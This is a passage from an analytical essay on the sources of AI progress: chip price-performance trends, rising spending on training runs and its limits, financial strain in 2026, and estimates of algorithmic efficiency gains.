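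The mix of tasks makes the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A modest shift between these tasks could change the average as much as a new model would, and the company warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder jobs, the figures understate progress. OpenAI's monthly records begin only in January 2026, and Google has released figures for a single period, so neither company's data can show whether everyday work sped up in 2024 along with the benchmarks.

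## How much chips have improved

Chips have the longest record of the three factors in effective compute. They have improved enormously, but for different reasons at different times. The process that made processors faster for most of the late twentieth century broke down around 2005.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A processor does arithmetic by switching transistors, tiny electrical switches, on and off. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. Moore was writing about manufacturing costs, specifically the "complexity for minimum component costs" (quoted in an OpenPOWER Foundation lecture), which is the number of components per chip at which each one is cheapest. People now use "Moore's law" for almost any improvement in computers, but having more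 transistors does not by itself make a processor run faster.

The speed came from a second regularity, which the engineer Robert Dennard described in the early 1970s. The power that a transistor uses as it switches is roughly

power = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance (which determines how much charge it takes to switch a transistor), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers make everything 1.4 times smaller and lower the voltage by the same factor. C falls by a factor of 1.4 and V² by about 2, while the smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many, all running 40% faster, without getting hotter.

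Dennard scaling failed because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. Lowering the supply voltage requires lowering the threshold at which a transistor switches on, and a transistor with a low threshold leaks current even when it is off. If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged, so fitting twice as many into the same area doubles the heat. Processors already used about 100 watts, roughly the limit for cheap air cooling, so designers stopped raising the clock speed. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) shows clock speed and chip power both levelling off after years of exponential growth. Clock speeds had risen from 25 megahertz in 1985 to 3 gigahertz in 2002. At that rate they would have reached about 270 gigahertz by 2018, but processors that year ran at about 4 gigahertz.

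Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. If 1% of a task must run in sequence, 64 cores finish it about 39 times faster than one core, and no number of cores can make it more than 100 times faster. On standard tests, the performance of general-purpose processors grew by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003. Growth then fell to 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 4% until 2018.

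Improvement in price-performance slowed too. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) compared the performance of chips with their inflation-adjusted prices and fitted trends whose slopes could change in 2005 and 2015. The table converts the paper's logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Yearly growth in price-performance, general-purpose processors | Yearly growth in price-performance, graphics chips |
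|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% | |
| 2005–2015 | 23% | 39% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21% |

The 3% is an average over four tests, and on one of them price-performance got worse by about 13% a year. On the other three it improved by an average of 9% a year, which is still far below the earlier rates.

### How AI chips kept improving

Most of the chips that train AI descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which calculate the colours of many pixels at once. A GPU's clock runs about a third as fast as a general-purpose processor's, but the GPU does roughly 100 times as many calculations in each tick. GPUs suit neural networks because nearly all of a network's work is matrix multiplication, in which a computer multiplies rows of numbers by columns and adds up the results. No entry in the answer depends on the others, so the chip can calculate many of them at once.

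Nvidia, which dominates the market, then redesigned its GPUs around matrix multiplication. In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, units that multiply two 4 × 4 matrices and add a third in one clock cycle. This takes 64 multiplications, each followed by an addition, whereas an ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle. By Nvidia's figures, peak speed rose from 21 trillion operations a second on its 2016 chip to 125 trillion on its 2017 chip.

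Designers also made the numbers shorter. Scientific programs usually store a number in 64 or 32 bits (binary digits), but neural networks tolerate rounding errors, and developers found that they could train them with 16 bits and later partly with 8. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need much less circuitry to multiply. Multiplying two 8-digit numbers by hand requires 64 single-digit products, while two 4-digit numbers require only 16, and the circuitry on a chip grows in much the same way. Since 2020, Nvidia's chips have also been able to skip multiplications by zero if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero.

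A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. In 2016 Nvidia began to use high-bandwidth memory, which has a much wider connection to the processor. The maximum rate at which its data-centre chips could fetch data more than doubled in one generation, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia's 2023 conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* breaks down a thousandfold gain in single-chip speed over ten years. The factor for skipping zeros comes from Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law*. Each factor's share is again calculated from its logarithm.

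| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (from 32 bits down to 8) | 16× | 40% |
| Instructions that do many operations at once | 12.5× | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 10% |

Smaller transistors mattered more than their very small share in Nvidia's accounting suggests, because they made room on the chip for the matrix units. Nvidia attributes the whole gain from those units to their design. The figures are for running finished models, which can use numbers with fewer bits than training can, and they don't account for price.

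### What a dollar buys

AI chips have become much faster, but also much more expensive. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips released from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed in 16-bit calculations grew by 62% a year and launch prices by 15%, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year. In 32-bit calculations, speed per dollar grew by 31% a year. Nvidia seldom publishes prices for these chips, so the per-dollar figures leave out about a third of them.

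The best figure for the current rate comes from Epoch AI, which uses estimated sales and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, doubling about every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Some chips are far better value than the average. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays close to the cost of production, while Nvidia's customers also pay its profit margin.

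Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The 49% therefore leaves out most of the gain from lower precision, though perhaps not all. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's B300 runs about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8.

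Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the computing power per dollar of leading machines rose 1.36× a year from 2019 to 2025 at a fixed 16 bits, and 1.51× a year at the fastest precision each machine offered. On a logarithmic scale, shorter numbers supplied about a quarter of the 1.51× growth. The 40% in Nvidia's breakdown is higher mainly because it starts from 32-bit chips and so includes the earlier move to 16 bits. Engineers who have reached 4 bits can halve the length only twice more, so this source of improvement will soon run out.

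Popular figures for chip improvement often ignore changes in numerical precision. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips improved a thousandfold from 2016 to 2024. The 2016 chip did 19 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The 2024 chip did 20,000 trillion, but on 4-bit numbers and skipping zeros. At 16 bits and without skipping zeros, it would do about an eighth as many, so the like-for-like gain is closer to 130-fold. The 2024 product also joins two large chips.

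A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to its performance when memory can't supply data fast enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by less than 8% a year. Bandwidth matters most when a trained model generates text, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Operators reduce the problem by processing many users' requests at once, so that each fetch serves all of them. Reasoning models generate long outputs, so they depend heavily on memory bandwidth, the part of the hardware that has improved least.

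### Whether progress follows time or production

Moore's law relates progress to the calendar, but chips don't improve just because a year has passed. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) traces another view to the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. In 1936 Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell as a power of the number already built, as workers gained experience and got better tools. In symbols, Wright's law is

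cost = a × Q^(−w)

Q is cumulative output (everything made so far), a is the cost of the first unit, and w is a constant. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). For example, if w is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

Now suppose that output grows exponentially, as e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate. Cumulative output is the sum of all past output, and once growth has gone on for a while, that sum also grows as e^(gt). Substituting it into Wright's law gives

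cost ∝ (e^(gt))^(−w) = e^(−wgt)

So cost falls exponentially at the rate wg, as it would if it depended on time alone. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that both laws can hold at once under these conditions. A good fit to one is therefore not evidence against the other.

Moore's law and Wright's law predict different costs when output growth changes. If sales stall, cost should keep falling under Moore's law but stop falling under Wright's, and a boom should make cost fall faster only under Wright's. Real industries seldom provide a clean test. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that cumulative output tends to follow a smooth exponential even when yearly output fluctuates, because adding up many years evens out the fluctuations. Researchers can also compare technologies whose output grows at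 different speeds, since under Wright's law the faster-growing ones should generally get cheaper faster.

Even a clear link between output and cost could exist only because cheaper products sell in larger numbers. If costs fell with time alone and each 1% fall in cost raised output by ε%, output would grow as cost^(−ε), so cost would fall as output^(−1/ε). The data would fit Wright's law perfectly, with w = 1/ε, even though nobody had learned anything from production. The most useful evidence would come from surges in output that had little to do with price, such as wartime orders for aircraft.

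The AI boom may be such a surge, but three years of data are not enough to rule out either law. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold grew fastest in 2023, whereas price-performance barely moved until mid-2024 and then rose quickly. That counts against Wright's law if learning lowers prices at once, but a new chip takes years to design, and strong demand can keep prices up while production costs fall. Computing power is also an awkward measure of output, because it rises whenever each chip gets better, even if factories make no more of them. If Wright's law is right, heavy spending on AI will itself speed up the improvement of chips, after a delay.

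### The industry's roadmaps

Chipmakers also planned the steady pace. Making a chip requires machines, materials and design software from many companies, and a machine that is ready years before everything else has no buyers. From the early 1990s the American industry published roadmaps, and an international version followed around 1998. The roadmaps set out how small transistors should be in each coming year, so that suppliers could prepare for the same date. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had good reason to spend whatever it took to keep up, even as the number of researchers needed rose steeply.

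Moore's law was therefore partly a target, and companies helped make the forecast come true by working to meet it. This also complicates the comparison with Wright's law. If companies work towards a date, costs will fall on schedule even when sales fluctuate, although sales pay for the next factory.

Physical limits and costs eventually disrupted the schedule. In the editions published between 2005 and 2013, the planned dates for a given transistor gate length slipped by three years and then by five. According to *Economics after Moore's Law*, the decline in transistor costs began to level off after 2011, and Intel moved from a two-year to a three-year cycle. By 2017 a factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion. The number of companies making the most advanced chips had fallen from 25 in the early 2000s to four.

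### Whether hardware progress sped up

Improvement in general-purpose processors clearly slowed over the last decade, while AI chips seem to have improved at a roughly constant rate. Coyle and Hampton found that improvement in GPUs slowed too, but they counted only 32-bit arithmetic up to 2022, which leaves out the gains from using shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per dollar rose 41% a year from 2007 to 2025, without adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI's rate since 2023, also unadjusted, is 45% a year, but the uncertainty in that estimate is much larger than the difference between the two rates.

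Comparing individual chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016. That is a gain of 49% a year over nine years, the same as the average rate since 2023. Nvidia's claims about speed per chip also imply a steady rate of improvement. William Dally, the company's chief scientist, put the gain at 5,000-fold over twelve years in a June lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). This figure and the earlier one, a thousandfold gain in ten years, both amount to roughly a doubling every year, although the newer figure relies on 4-bit numbers and on putting several chips in one package. The pace is not unprecedented. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has grown by 69% a year since 2007, a little more slowly than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s.

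Price-performance has doubled every year since mid-2024, which would be a real acceleration if it lasted. But this growth followed a year and a half of almost none, and a new generation of chips always brings a step up. The timing doesn't match the rise in capability scores, which sped up in 2024 while price-performance was nearly flat. It better matches the faster progress inside one leading laboratory since October 2025, because Blackwell chips made up most new spending by then. Even so, the industry's total supply of new computing power did not suddenly start growing faster.

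The switch from general-purpose processors to GPUs may have contributed a single large jump to the rise in training compute after 2010. In 2017 Nvidia estimated that a well-known image-recognition network ran at least 35 times faster on a GPU. On a logarithmic scale, a 35-fold gain is about a quarter of the millionfold growth that the trend after 2010 implies over ten years. But researchers could make that switch only once, and training compute has kept growing at about the same rate since.

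Before 2010, training compute grew by about 52% a year. AI chips have since improved per dollar at close to that rate, so developers with a fixed budget could nearly have kept to the old trend just by buying new chips. Improvement in price-performance accounts for only about a quarter, on a logarithmic scale, of the 5× yearly growth in compute for frontier language models. Developers got the rest by using more chips and running them for longer.

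## How much more has been spent, and why

A developer can make a training run bigger by using more chips, buying faster ones or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how much each has contributed since 2018. It selected 63 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, excluding those that were only fine-tuned from an existing model. It then fitted an exponential trend to each quantity. Each share of growth is again calculated from logarithms.

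| What grew | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

These rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, while training compute grew 4.2× a year in the same set of models. The gap comes from missing data, since developers often disclose only the number of chips or only the length of the run. Among models with complete records, the product grew 4.3× a year.

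Epoch AI tested whether its choices of data and method affected the result. When it included only the five largest models of each period, the share of growth due to the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%, but the difference was within the margin of error. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4× to 1.6× a year. Chip speed rises in steps as new generations arrive, but fitting a stepped curve gave much the same yearly rate. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier. That would account for about 7% of growth, but the estimate is based on 22 models and Epoch AI left it out.

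### What money bought

More chips and longer runs both cost money, because developers pay for every hour of chip time. Together they raised the chip-hours in a leading run by about 2.6× a year. Newer, faster chips also cost more. If the price of a chip-hour rose in line with launch prices, by 15% a year, developers' spending on a run grew 3.0× a year, and speed per dollar improved by only 1.23× a year. On that assumption, spending accounts for 84% of the growth since 2018, compared with 73% if the price of a chip-hour had stayed the same.

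Spending also explains most of the growth over the longer period since 2010, according to Epoch AI. If speed per dollar rose 41% a year, spending's share was about 77%.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network that drew wide attention to deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) in 2012, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as much. Chips improving at 41% a year would have provided about 80 times more computing for the same money over that period. Developers got the rest of the increase, a factor of roughly 13 million, by spending more.

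Higher spending explains an even larger share of the speed-up in training compute around 2010 than of the growth since. On a constant budget, better chips would only have kept training compute near its old trend, but budgets have roughly tripled each year. Apart from the one-off gain from switching to graphics chips, nearly all of the acceleration therefore came from higher spending.

### Costs and capacity now

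Developers rarely publish the cost of their largest runs, but it can be roughly estimated. Todd put the cost of renting an H100 at about $2 an hour in spring 2026. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 420 million chip-hours and cost about $830 million. At threefold growth a year, the largest run would cost about $4 billion by the end of 2026. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) also calls developing a leading model a multi-billion-dollar undertaking, though that also includes paying for staff and failed experiments.

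Company budgets are better documented. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that industry-wide capital spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output. Nvidia's sales show how abruptly the spending rose. Its data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023, $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

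Epoch AI counts the resulting capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, perhaps 16 million of them were running by then. The total sold tripled during 2025, and another year at that rate would bring it to about 60 million by the end of 2026.

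Most of this capacity does not train leading models. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest goes to tasks such as ranking social media posts, making images and running other companies' models.

Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has risen by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022, but Epoch AI's data imply much less. Its estimates of Nvidia's installed chips add up to about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second in early 2022, equivalent to about 420,000 H100s. Growth from there to the equivalent of 20 million H100s is about 48-fold, and the true figure is probably lower, because the starting point leaves out chips from Google and other makers. Continued growth until spring 2026, when Newman was writing, would raise the figure to perhaps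 75-fold.

The larger number may come from Epoch AI's sales data, which exclude chips sold before 2022 and begin with the equivalent of about 47,000 H100s in the first quarter of that year. Treating that first-quarter figure as the world's total capacity gives growth of several hundredfold. The correction barely weakens Newman's argument, though, because even a 48-fold rise in under four years needs explaining.

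Spending explains the later speed-ups less well than the one around 2010. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's own figures for electrical capacity that the company's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which is very fast but steady growth. The surge in chip sales in 2023 may have made the change of pace in 2024 possible by giving developers the spare capacity to train reasoning models. Even so, that would not show that extra chips alone raised the scores.

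Higher spending is a more plausible explanation for part of Anthropic's recent progress. Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute was one of the two most likely explanations for the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. A company that increases its budget unusually fast gets the next year's improvement early, but it can't keep increasing its budget that fast.

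### Why the money came

Companies could have spent more on AI long before they did. An explanation has to show why they could expand so quickly, why they expected larger runs to work, and why they kept paying as the bills grew. The argument runs as follows:

1. The chips, factories and text that large language models needed already existed, and companies could redirect them cheaply.
2. Scaling laws let developers predict what a larger training run would achieve.
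3. Successful products attracted revenue and funding, and rivalry made it costly to hold back.
4. Companies therefore raised spending much faster than chips improved, and training compute grew accordingly.

Newman argues that AI could grow quickly because it had unused resources to draw on. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories can switch to a new design without starting again. Vast amounts of digital text were available for training, and most office work already took place on computers, which provided tasks to automate. He compares this with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

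Sales figures support him. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped about 7 million chips from its two main AI generations outside China over roughly three years. That is few compared with 100 million graphics chips a year, although an AI chip is much larger and needs more expensive memory. Most of the money did not go to manufacturing either. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to produce, excluding research and design, while Nvidia's chief executive gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000. Much of the spending was therefore Nvidia's profit, and AI took fewer real resources from the rest of the economy than the totals suggest.

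Idle resources make fast growth possible, but companies also need a reason to pay for it. A company considering a run a hundred times larger than its last had to worry that it might not work, and scaling laws reduced that risk. Suppose a developer trains one small model for $10,000 and another for $100,000, and the reducible error falls from 1.00 to 0.79. If the power law holds, a $1 million run will bring it to 0.63 and a $100 million run to 0.40. The developer has spent $110,000 to learn roughly what a $100 million run would achieve, though in practice it needs a few more small runs to estimate the error that no model can remove. A small mistake in the exponent wouldn't ruin the forecast. If the true value were 0.09 instead of 0.1, the $100 million run would still reach 0.44.

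Few research projects offer investors a forecast like this. A drug company, for example, can't run a trial at a ten-thousandth of full scale and calculate from it how well the drug will work.

Scaling laws forecast only prediction error, and customers do not pay for lower error as such. Developers still had to guess which abilities would appear at a given level of error and what those abilities would be worth. The early laws were also wrong about how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected them in 2022. The laws cannot have started the growth in training compute, which had been fast for a decade when the first widely used ones for language models appeared in 2020. They mattered more afterwards, when a single run became too expensive to start without a forecast of the result. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2,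 and GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

ChatGPT then showed that people would pay for AI. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue alone reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Computing capacity was already growing fast before ChatGPT. By the same estimates used to check Newman's figure, the total power of Nvidia's AI chips rose about 16-fold in the three years to early 2022, or 2.5× a year, not far below the tripling of the world's stock in 2025. Keeping up such a rate later cost far more, because the stock to be multiplied was much larger. It is hard to see who would have paid for this without a popular product.

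AI revenue has not directly paid for most of this spending. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, far less than the industry's capital spending of nearly $1 trillion. Much of the money has come from older businesses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and capital spending now consumes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. AI revenue contributed more by convincing these companies and outside investors that further spending would eventually be profitable.

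Rivalry explains why companies did not wait for better evidence. If AI becomes as valuable as its developers expect, a company that holds back may lose its existing customers as well as the new market. Spending heavily can therefore be rational even when the average return is poor. Newman counts five companies that have been able to spend enough to develop leading models, and he thinks three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) have had disappointing results. His verdict on Google is harsh, but the pattern is more consistent with a race than with careful investment in proven returns.

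Even an unsuccessful competitor's spending can help the leaders. xAI built a data centre called Colossus 1 in record time, but Anthropic had more customers for the chips. xAI then agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year.

### Whether investment only followed ideas

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that money was the cause, because each time the larger sums arrived after somebody had an idea and showed that it worked. On this view, investment helped develop good ideas further but explains little by itself. Investors paid for neural networks after AlexNet had worked, for large language models after researchers had invented the Transformer (the 2017 network design behind nearly all of them), and for giant data centres after ChatGPT had attracted users. Epoch AI tentatively gives a similar account of the earlier growth in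 training compute, in which developers saw that deep learning improved with scale and then built larger clusters of chips.

The order of events is broadly right, and it matters most for the speed-up around 2010. Developers had little reason to triple their budgets every year until they had a method that made the extra spending worthwhile. xAI's results also show that money is not enough. Grok 4 used more training compute than any other model in Epoch AI's records up to September 2025, yet xAI did not become the leader.

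But proving an idea itself became expensive, so the objection is wrong to treat proof as something that comes before spending. The original Transformer took about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, took about 350,000 times as much. A chatbot that could attract hundreds of millions of users could not have been built on the 2017 budget, so investors had to fund the demonstration that persuaded other investors.

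A single invention also can't explain growth that continues year after year. Spending on the largest training runs kept multiplying after the Transformer was invented. Later ideas helped, and some made larger runs possible, but a 2025 model used so much more compute than a 2017 one mostly because its developer spent more. Ideas explain why the money went into neural networks and why it earned a return. But ideas and investment multiply each other's effects, so investment's dependence on ideas doesn't mean that ideas deserve the larger share of the credit.

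### Why such growth is temporary

Spending, unlike the other causes, has an obvious limit. Suppose the largest training run costs $5 billion, slightly more than the estimate above, and the cost triples every year. After five years, a single run would cost $1.2 trillion, more than the whole industry now spends on AI chips and data centres in a year. After another five years, it would cost more than twice the world's current annual output. Slower growth would only delay the problem. If the cost doubled each year, it would still pass $1 trillion in the eighth year.

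If spending levelled off, compute would keep growing, because the same budget would buy better chips each year. But growth would slow from 4–5× a year to about 1.4–1.5×, close to the rate before 2010.

The length of training runs may reach a limit sooner. A developer largely fixes its chips and methods when a run begins, so a run that starts earlier has more time but worse technology. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date T, and the effective compute from each day of training grows at a continuous rate g with the date on which the run starts. A run that starts at time s then provides effective compute in proportion to

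e^(gs) × (T − s)

Calculus gives the best length for a training run, T − s, as 1/g. If chips improve 1.4× a year and software 3×, then g is the natural logarithm of 4.2, or about 1.44, and the best length is a little over eight months. Starting earlier would produce a worse model on the same date.

Epoch AI puts the limit on the length of training runs at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If run lengths then stopped growing while the other trends continued, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2× to about 2.7× a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but they would then reach the financial limit sooner.

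The leading companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their share were 20% and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the industry's.

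If chips improve by 49% a year, quadrupling the whole industry's computing capacity each year would require capital spending to grow about 2.7-fold annually. Spending that started at 1% of world output would reach almost a fifth of it in three years. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI made the economy grow far faster.

### Signs of strain in 2026

Chips are the clearest case of demand exceeding supply. The price of renting them had been falling by about 30% a year as newer models became more efficient, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in the first months of 2026. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it ran short and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The company had made its first operating profit the quarter before.

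Some evidence also suggests that the shortage is easing. Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for raw computing power. High prices give manufacturers good reason to expand, so a shortage in one year doesn't prove that supply has reached a lasting limit.

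Electricity is a constraint that takes longer to ease, because power plants and grid connections take years to build. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year, and Human Progress quotes Epoch AI's projection that the largest would need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if that continued. WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) reports that cloud companies leased more than 7.4 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity in one quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024. It also describes political trouble over rising electricity bills near the sites. These figures show how quickly demand is growing, but not whether a lack of power has held back any training run.

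Companies have committed to spend far more money than they have. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had committed to spend $895.4 billion through 2045, mostly on computing, according to a Fortune report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. That is nearly seven times the $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments.

The headline number is easy to misread because it covers almost two decades, averaging about $47 billion a year. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, roughly a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company can probably meet the first year's payments, but it has little room for a fall in revenue. Its growth has already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, as Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* reports from the same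 filing.

Suppliers have begun to carry part of the risk. In a $63 billion deal from October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom's equipment and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for too little, Broadcom will cover part of the loss, up to about $43 billion. If demand collapses, a supplier that guarantees its customer's debts loses money on the guarantee as well as sales. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, notes that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

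Investors have grown more worried about whether AI spending will earn a return. Income Magazine reports that rising interest rates could make it harder for data-centre developers to raise money, and that heavy investment is straining the cash flow of large technology companies. Tighter financing would slow the growth of training compute only after a delay, because companies order much of their capacity a year or more in advance.

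## What better algorithms contributed

Developers can build better models without spending more by getting more out of the chips they have. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared GPT models on that test and inferred that software made training compute 2 to 5 times more effective each year. Spending on the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year, so software may have contributed about as much as money.

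The evidence for the contribution of better algorithms is much weaker than the evidence for spending. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.1× to 300×, including their margins of error. Much of the gain may also have depended on growing budgets.

### How researchers measure software progress

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and track how fast that compute falls. If a score took 10²⁴ FLOP in one year and 10²³ two years later, the gain was about 3.2× a year. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 by rebuilding 15 well-known models. According to Epoch AI, they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network, had fallen by a factor of 44. Over seven years, that is a gain of about 1.7× a year.

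Only a few models reach any particular score, so one unusual pair can badly distort an estimate of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply a gain of about 244 million-fold in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that choosing a hard target score instead of an easy one could also change the estimated pace about tenfold.

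The other method fits one formula to many models at once. In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues added two factors to the scaling law:

L = E + A / (pN)^α + B / (qD)^β

The factor p is how efficiently a model uses its parameters, and q is how efficiently it uses its training tokens. Both grow by a constant percentage each year. If q doubles, a new model learns as much from one token as an older model learned from two. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3× down to 1.8× a year. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar range, 2 to 6×. For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu had already estimated in 2022, using about a hundred models, that the compute needed halved every 9 months,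 with an interval from 4 to 25 months.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with the kind of combined capability score on which the ECI is based. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

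This result is fragile because it depends on dividing by k. The less extra compute helps, the more of the improvement must come from software. Two of Meta's model families implied gains of 4× and 5× a year, but the third, with a k of only 0.12, implied 20×.

Other estimates differ just as widely. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated 3× a year. The same year, Scher used the first method again in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and tracked how fast the compute needed to reach many capability levels fell. The 60× in the title comes from giving some levels more weight than others. The median across levels was 16×, and Scher's overall guess was 20×.

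| Estimate | Field | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images | 1.7× | |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI (Scher's overall guess) | Language | 20× | 2× to 200× |

Anson Ho reviewed most of these figures for Epoch AI in February 2026. Newer data had widened the interval from his own 2024 study to between 1.5× and 64×. His best guess for all training, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though he acknowledged that this guess was rough.

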